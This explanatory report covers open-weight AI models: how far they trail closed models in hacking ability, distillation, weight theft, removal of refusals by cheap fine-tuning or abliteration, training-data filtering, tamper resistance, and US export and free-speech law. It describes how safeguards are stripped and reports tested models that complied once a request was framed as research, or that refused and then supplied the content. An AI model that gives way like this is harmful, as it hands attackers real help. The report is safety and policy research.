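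Developers' own results can be more flattering. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 came behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it had tested on the same V8 flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reports that Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines several tests, put the same model six to seven months behind.

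*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two models matched on three new networks with stronger security than the old ones, though neither got all the way through the hardest. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi's weights on 4 November, about five months later, so the institute concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. Seven months after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model comparable to its successor, Mythos 5.

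According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further rather than training a new model from scratch. Kimi K3's weights had been public since 27 July, so in principle another well-funded group could have done similar training and got a similar result. Testing Kimi K3 on the day of its release would not have shown what further training could add. Few groups have the chips and skill to retrain a model of that size, but the example suggests that others may be able to build a dangerous model much sooner if they can start from published weights.

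### When a small group could train one from scratch

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better methods need less arithmetic. The same improvements let the developer that spends the most build a better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown, who described the access effect in a 2023 paper, call this the performance effect. A government can therefore usually learn from that developer's models what many other people will be able to do later.

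If the cost of reaching a given standard halves every h months, it takes h × log₂(C₁/C₂) months to fall from C₁ to C₂. The 44-fold fall for image classifiers over seven years amounts to about 5.5 halvings, or one about every 15 months. At that rate, a fall from $100 million to $1 million, which is about 6.6 halvings, takes about eight and a half years.

Methods for training language models have improved faster. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

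| The cost halves every | Time for a $100 million run to cost $1 million |
|---|---|
| 15.4 months (image classifiers) | 8.5 years |
| 14 months | 7.8 years |
| 8 months (central estimate for language models) | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 2.8 years |

If chips also do 30% more arithmetic per dollar each year, the central estimate drops from 4.4 years to about 3.5. However, Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past improvement came from methods that help mainly at large scale, so costs may fall more slowly for someone with a small budget.

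Comparisons between individual models can suggest much faster declines in the compute needed to match a capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index the following January, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 86 times fewer. But the figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and comparing a developer that uses compute heavily with one that uses it sparingly exaggerates how quickly the requirement falls for developers in general. Moonshot may also have learned from other companies' models.

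A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost about $8 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments, if H100 chips cost $2 an hour each and worked at two-fifths of their top speed. Many companies could afford that, but most criminal groups would find it far easier to download a model. If developers keep publishing models, people won't need to train their own, and they won't need expensive hardware for long either. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier, and sometimes more recent ones.

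### Distillation

Distillation can shorten the lag because a follower that trains its model on the leader's answers avoids much of the trial and error needed to find good ones. DeepSeek made the small versions of R1 by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with the full model. Developers often distill their own models without objection, but distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service is disputed.

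In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and cost $15 per million tokens, the exchanges would have cost about $480,000 in total, far less than training a leading model. Even DeepSeek's share would have been enough to teach a model something, given how few examples were used to train the small versions of R1. The account and exchange counts come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check.

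Similar accusations followed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond when asked for comment. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic's models.

The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's poor hacking results support accusations that Moonshot copied from other models. Copying from models whose safeguards block hacking requests would have given Moonshot plenty of good answers about programming and few about attacks. But a developer that gave hacking little attention would get the same pattern. Whatever the reason, the weakness had largely disappeared in K3.1 Pro within about three months.

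In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei said distillation would not let China match or surpass the American frontier. To make distillation harder, providers can restrict access, look for groups of accounts that send similar questions, and hide the reasoning a model does before it answers. These measures are not foolproof, because ordinary customers also send millions of requests and a distiller can spread its questions over many accounts.

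### Theft

Theft would end the lag at once for the thief, but there is no public confirmation that anyone has stolen a leading developer's best model. Less capable closed models have leaked. In October 2022 somebody broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image models appeared on BitTorrent. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of a language model that Mistral had not published.

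Thieves have also taken secrets other than model weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message board and read staff discussions about its technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres. Such material is not a working model, but it can save a rival months of experiments.

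The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send out of a building at one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, the same transfer takes more than nine days, which leaves more time to notice it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to use such limits. They don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, and in 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal weights.

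### What could lengthen the lag

A shortage of chips probably does more to stop Chinese developers from taking the lead than to stop them from following. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to train more powerful models than the US can, and Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July because it had too few computers. But matching an old capability takes less computation than reaching a new one. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training computation.

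Progress inside the closed laboratories may also have sped up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a model six months behind has a loss 0.078 higher, a difference that would have taken three and a half years to close at the old rate. Open-weight models could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability grew.

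This lead may not last. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation for the jump: OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already had. If so, the jump was largely catching up, and competitors could do much the same.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss figures, makes the same point. A follower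 with a worse base model may partly make up for it with more reinforcement learning, as Moonshot seems to have done at hacking with K3.1 Pro.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the best can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

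The simplest way for the lag to lengthen would be for the developers who now publish strong models to stop. Some show signs of doing so. DeepSeek now requires separate approval to release weights, and Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, though only by weeks. If only one company stopped, the effect would be limited. Had Moonshot never published Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo would still have been available on 3 December, 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure. The lag would have grown from three months to at most six.

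### What defenders can do in a few months

A software company with good engineers can fix many security flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 in Firefox in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Work with Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes in one version, and Mozilla rated 180 of those flaws as high severity. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old.

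According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the team began with small experiments using Claude Opus 4.6, in which engineers watched the model work and adjusted its instructions. The team then ran many copies at once, each searching one file for flaws, and connected them to Mozilla's existing system for removing duplicates and tracking repairs. Because Opus 4.6 was public, the team had much of the process ready before it used the restricted Mythos Preview. The pace was still hard on Firefox's engineers, who had been "working around the clock" since February, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

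Defenders can also use the time to deliver security fixes faster. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix in its code before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user. A company that expects attackers to have this ability soon can keep fixes private until the update is ready, or release the update sooner.

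Organisations that depend on other people's software have fewer options. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In four months, a hospital could check that its backups work, close remote connections it doesn't need, and separate old equipment from the rest of its network. It probably couldn't replace the scanners that run on unsupported software. A country couldn't build vaccine factories or get every DNA supplier to screen orders in that time either.

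Defenders also need to know that the delay has started. Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, so Mozilla and others knew roughly what to expect from the open-weight models that would follow. If a developer withholds a dangerous model without telling anyone, most defenders may not learn of the new ability until another developer publishes it.

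## Whether an open model can be made safe to release

If a model's safeguards kept working after strangers downloaded it, defenders would need less of a head start and governments would have less reason to block releases. But anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals. Researchers have had more success with models that never learned the dangerous material, at least in biology.

### Why refusals don't last

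Refusal training usually comes late, after the model has learned chemistry, programming and much else. It changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to answer, or edit the weights directly to remove the refusals, a method called abliteration.

An open model can be retrained for a few hundred dollars. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. In April 2026 researchers from Brown University, the Anthropic Fellows Program and other institutions fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 with less than $500 of computing, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* The model's original training run might have cost $8 million, about 16,000 times as much.

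OpenAI did the same to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retrained model refused almost nothing and could still answer graduate-level science questions as well as before. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, other people have posted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals, so most users don't need to retrain it themselves.

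Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives some idea of how much difference the refusals make. The London non-profit tested 27 models with almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist activity. Two were open models with their refusals removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals, and about a third gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

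Many intact models were also fairly easy to persuade. When the testers presented a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. In 15% of all answers, the model first refused and then supplied the content. Models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those concerning knives, improvised chemical weapons or how to get a gun.

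Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. But Falcon3's result applies only to the version its developer published, and a user could remove the refusals that earned it. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test for terrorist uses before release, and governments to track the spread of models whose refusals have been removed. It doesn't want a ban on open models.

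The benchmark probably understates how much help a persistent user could get, because the testers asked each question once, in English, and covered only 26 of their 151 listed uses. But a model that never refuses may still give bad advice. Refusals leave a model's capabilities intact, so a developer who wants a lasting safeguard has to limit those capabilities.

### Leaving dangerous material out

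One way to do this is to remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from everything and the others from filtered text. The filter worked as follows:

1. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on topics relevant to biological weapons.
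2. A program searched all the training text for those terms and flagged documents that contained at least two.
3. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the main training text.
4. For the last stage of training, a more lenient version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

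O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The standard question set was a poor test, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one.

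In the more important test, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker might, by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The fine-tuning ran for about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied after the main training and scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

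| What the attacker does | Filtered training text | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model on the missing biology | Resists for 10,000 steps | Gives way much sooner |
| Retrains it on ordinary Wikipedia text | Unaffected | Gives way quickly |
| Supplies a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Resists |
| Retrains it and supplies the passage | Fails | Fails |

Using both defences together did not stop the last attack either.

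### How much work it takes to undo filtering

Ten thousand steps is far more than earlier safeguards had withstood, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At $3 an hour per chip, that would cost about $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 creating the documents and test questions used in this experiment. An attacker wouldn't need the questions, but might still have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. That would stop most lone criminals, but anyone who succeeded could post the result for everyone.

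The attack also used very little text, about 0.06% of what the models had learned from. An attacker with more text could presumably restore more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment on Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left some viral genomes out of its training. Researchers who fine-tuned Evo 2 on those genomes improved some of the abilities that the developers had wanted to limit. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost ability came back.

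*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual words or passages from training data instead of whole documents. It suggests that a developer could add the removed material back fairly efficiently for approved users, while an outsider would find this expensive. But an outsider such as a government or a large company could afford the same retraining as the developer.

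Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half and reused an older filter for material on weapons. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full biology datasets, and found no clear difference in biology. A model trained on half the textbooks on a subject can still learn most of their content, particularly if the books repeat one another. Developers who say they filtered their training data should therefore also report how much they removed and what the model can still do.

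### Information supplied while the model is running

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information supplied to it. In the test with supplied passages, O'Brien and colleagues asked 1,000 biology questions and gave the model the summary of a scientific paper that contained each answer, and the filtered models did well. Agent tooling makes this weakness worse because an agent with a search tool can look for such papers by itself and may find information missing from the model's weights.

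O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could find it without the model. This is a good answer for a single fact, but a weaker one for a long project that requires finding dozens of papers, understanding them and noticing where they conflict. An agent can do much of that work for a person who couldn't do it themselves.

A lack of background knowledge might still slow such an agent down. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web for technical answers better than novices do, because they know what to look for and can recognise a wrong answer. The same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test on large ones. The result would matter a great deal for biology, because if an agent without the background knowledge does nearly as well as one that has it, filtering offers little protection except against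 misuse of a chatbot without internet access.

### Training a model to resist changes

The best hope for some developers is to make a finished model hard to retrain. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates a retraining attack during training and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. If this worked, developers could protect an existing model without training a new one from scratch on filtered text.

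Defences against harmful fine-tuning have performed poorly so far. Their developers often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of it. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold out for only several hundred steps. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and its ability to write fluently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that an attacker can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples.

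Part of the problem is that the inventors of a defence choose which attacks to test it against. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to correct this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with special defences. Common tests make defences easier to compare, but they don't remove the attacker's main advantage. A developer has to settle on a defence before publishing the weights, and an attacker can then study it for years and try as many methods as he likes.

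Teaching a model falsehoods has not worked well either. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote scientific papers to include wrong information about biological threats and added them to the training text. The models took slightly longer to learn the correct material afterwards, but the false papers often raised their scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even wrong papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

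Resistance might last longer if developers built it in from the beginning. *DETER* (November 2026) explores this by using the dangerous text a filter would discard to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject. This is more difficult than filtering because the developer has to show the model the dangerous material without letting it learn the skill.

### Removable modules

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people who need it. A vaccine laboratory may want a model that understands viruses, but training a separate model for each kind of customer would cost too much. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the AI company AE Studio, proposes a way to make several versions of a model in one training run.

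A method called GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the network for every risky subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology modules always learn from it, but the main network learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the modules. The developer can switch the virology modules off for the public and leave them on for a laboratory, or delete them from a copy of the model before publishing its weights.

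The researchers measure success with a "compute ratio":

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same score ÷ training the ordinary model received

A ratio of 1 means the modular model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

A small experiment with children's stories illustrates this. With the module for stories about alien encounters switched on, the model's ratio on those stories was 0.99. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, its ratio on deadline stories was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model never trained on them. The ratio doesn't drop to zero because a model learns a good deal about any children's story from the others.

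Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching modules off worked about as well as filtering and took a fifth as much training for the five versions they compared. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and turning on several at once did no harm.

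GRAM also worked better than filtering when the training text was only partly labelled. When the researchers labelled only half of it by subject, the ratio on subjects that the model was supposed to lack was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Nobody can label trillions of words perfectly, so this could be an advantage in practice.

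It is less clear how well GRAM would resist an attacker. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens of text, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while knowledge they had tried to erase from a finished model mostly came back. They expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model. As with filtering, an attacker could also supply the missing knowledge while the model is running.

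Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion weights and found that the gap between what a model knew and what it was supposed to lack grew with size, which is encouraging. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a related technique on models of up to 32 billion weights, but to remove bad habits rather than dangerous knowledge. Kimi K3 is nearly 90 times larger than the largest of these models. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

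If the method works on large models, a developer could publish a version without the risky modules and offer the full version to approved users through a hosted service.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Since no safeguard is certain to last, a developer can estimate how much harm its model could do without any. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to do this by making the model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, a method Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

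For biology, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, trained it to use a web browser and had it practise on specialist problems. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and browsing. The retrained model scored lower than o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point higher on the other. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

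For hacking, the model was trained on 264 puzzles from security competitions and hardly improved. It scored below o3 throughout, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from poor time management, misusing its tools or stopping too early.

OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its threshold for high risk. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives a novice real help in making a known threat. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology with open models but would not increase it greatly, and released the weights.

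Wallace and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses in the tests. The training data left out many skills, and the agent tooling was simple. The comparison with other open models was also uneven because OpenAI had not retrained them, but this made gpt-oss look more dangerous.

Even so, OpenAI did more than most developers. Casper and colleagues examined the reports on ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned removing harmful material from the training data, often in a sentence or two, but only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described tests on deliberately altered versions of the model. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. Thinking Machines has since published similar tests of Inkling.

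### Why comparisons with existing models drift

OpenAI's decision depended partly on what other models could already do. This comparison is a sensible way to estimate marginal risk, but it works poorly as a permanent limit. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to four points higher on a biology test than the best open model available. After ten releases, the best open model could score 40 points higher than at the start without any developer breaking the rule. Petropoulos and colleagues call this kind of comparison a moving target.

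Closed models can also raise the baseline against which an open release is judged. OpenAI used o3 to represent what an attacker could already get by tricking a hosted service, although it keeps controls over o3 that it gave up for gpt-oss. A developer making the same argument about hacking in December 2026 could cite Kimi K3.1 Pro to justify releasing a model far more capable than o3.

Wallace and colleagues recognise the danger and advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the increase. Zhang (2026) shows why in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. On one test of practical knowledge about biological threats, the best open and closed models all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A new model could therefore match its rivals on such a test and still be very useful to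 an attacker.

A fixed limit avoids the drift, but someone has to set it and decide which attacker to worry about. Zhang wants developers to state their assumptions about an attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing. A model that can't help a novice in a weekend might help a trained biologist with a year and a laboratory. Zhang also quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but can't prove that it's safe.

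### What researchers still don't know

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, divided among five stages in the life of an open-weight model. The table gives one example from each stage.

| Stage | Unsolved problem |
|---|---|
| Choosing the training text | Whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless documents |
| Training against tampering | How to stop an altered model from using harmful information that someone gives it |
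| Testing | Which of the many possible alterations testers should try |
| Releasing in stages | How to let people run part of a model while the developer keeps the rest |
| Tracing | How to mark a model so that the mark survives later changes |

A developer could keep some control by releasing only part of a model and keeping the rest on its own server, so that users couldn't run the model without connecting to it. But the two parts would have to exchange data constantly, which is slow, and attackers have reconstructed the missing part of small models. A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form, so that people could run the model only on requests the developer had processed. Existing methods for this can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, which are far too small to be useful here.

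The UK AI Security Institute's researchers think the most useful steps for now are filtering the training data and giving auditors full access to the weights before release, so the auditors can test altered versions of the model. They don't think any current technique can guarantee safety.

### Why filtering may suit biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, such as how to make a particular virus more infectious, which a model is unlikely to learn from novels or recipes. Filtering works less well on general tendencies, such as writing insults, which need no specialist knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also finds that filtering may do more to prevent complex harms, such as help with weapons, than simple ones.

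Hacking depends much less on rare facts. To break into a system, a model has to read code, notice mistakes, write programs and keep trying when something fails, all of which an ordinary programming assistant also has to do. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss fit this. Extra training on hacking hardly helped, because the model's main problems were in carrying out long tasks of any kind. A later model that is better at long tasks would probably be better at hacking too, even if its developer had removed every document about hacking from the training data.

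Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to be an example, since it matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks although Moonshot had cut hacking data from its training. The filtering clearly did not keep the model from being dangerous. It may have made the model less capable than it would otherwise have been, but Moonshot hasn't published an unfiltered version for comparison.

The cybersecurity results for GRAM don't establish whether an open model can be made safe to release either. Roland and colleagues trained the cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model could predict the text of similar papers, but they did not test whether it could break into computer systems. They also accept that there may be no way to separate skills that overlap heavily.

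Even a perfect filter for hacking would remove an ability that defenders and programmers need. Attackers use the same ability to find flaws that helped Mozilla repair Firefox, and millions of programmers need at least some of it. In biology, fewer people need the most dangerous knowledge, and they could use a hosted model. A developer could therefore reasonably publish a model with the riskiest biology filtered out, if testers had first given it a search tool and scientific papers and found that it still couldn't help much with the filtered topics. If a model is dangerously good at hacking, the developer would have to hold back the weights, at least until defenders had fixed the flaws it could find.

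## What governments have tried, and how far the law reaches

A developer that finds its model dangerously good at hacking can withhold the weights, but few laws could force it to. No government appears to have stopped a developer from publishing the weights of a finished model. The United States has come closest to controlling models directly, through its export controls on sensitive technology.

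### The export rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with chips but also put model weights on the list of controlled exports for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to export a closed model's weights to most countries if training the model had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

The rule exempted all published weights. An American company would have needed permission to copy its best model to a data centre in Brazil, but not to post the same file on a public website, where people in Brazil could download it. Officials thought that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time. The largest American open model, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken a little under 4 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the limit.

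Exporters did not have to comply with most of the changes until 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule, so nobody learned how well it would have worked. The limit would probably have become less effective over time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 exceeded the limit several times over, while Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher than Grok 4, reached only about a seventeenth of the limit.

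### The order against two hosted models

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

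The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow weakness that revealed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

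The legal basis for the order was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department can require a licence only for an export. Sending weights abroad is clearly an export, and a rule on "deemed exports" also covers giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. But someone who uses Fable 5 never receives the weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

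The department could argue that access amounts to a transfer because a foreign company might distil the model from its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this argument doubtful, because the department doesn't treat a foreigner's access to a finished program in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from the program. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under export law.

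The episode shows that a government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model in an afternoon, even with a doubtful legal argument, because one company controls it. The government had no comparable power over GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published the next day, according to Lawfare. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls", and the American company Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models to keep control of their systems. Saif Khan, an analyst quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to lean somewhat further towards Chinese open-weight models. The order was intended to reduce risk, but it gave customers a reason to switch, though marketing and forecasts don't prove that they did.

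The US government also set up a voluntary review in 2026 that lets developers give it access to top models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order behind the review disclaims any licensing requirement, according to an October analysis in *Lawfare*. The review appears to leave out open-weight models, which the government can't withdraw once they are released.

### Published information

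Export regulations don't cover published information or software, which broadly means anything available to the public without limits on passing it on. The law can therefore control private copies of a model's weights fairly easily, and perhaps hosted services, but not weights that anyone can download. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think the Chinese government supports open release partly because the US has no legal tools for regulating published weights.

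The Commerce Department wrote the exemption and could narrow it. In 2020 it made an exception for files used to 3D-print guns, which stay under export controls even if someone posts them online. A similar exception for models with certain dangerous abilities could require American developers to get a licence before publishing them. It might also affect Chinese models on Hugging Face, because a download from a US server to a user abroad can count as an export.

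To comply with export law, a hosting site would have to check who its users are and where they live. An article in Just Security argues that these checks would destroy open access and still do little about domestic misuse, because an American criminal who downloads a model from an American server isn't exporting anything. Export law is better suited to keeping technology from foreign rivals than from criminals.

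### Whether weights are speech

Any American law against publishing weights could also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both, and he sued.

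*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that a federal court then ruled that Snuffle's source code was speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It later withdrew its ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein publish. The withdrawn ruling has no legal force, though other courts often cite it.

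In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. A government might be able to restrict model weights for the same reason, even if they are speech.

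Rozenshtein thinks weights usually aren't speech, because even an expert can't read billions of numbers and understand the method, as a programmer can with a short piece of source code. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though showing someone the padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works. He allows for exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights to protest regulation.

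In 1995, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book because the export rules didn't cover books, and volunteers in Europe later scanned it. Printing Kimi K3's weights the same way would take 560 million pages, at 5,000 numbers to a page, and the pages would reveal little to a reader.

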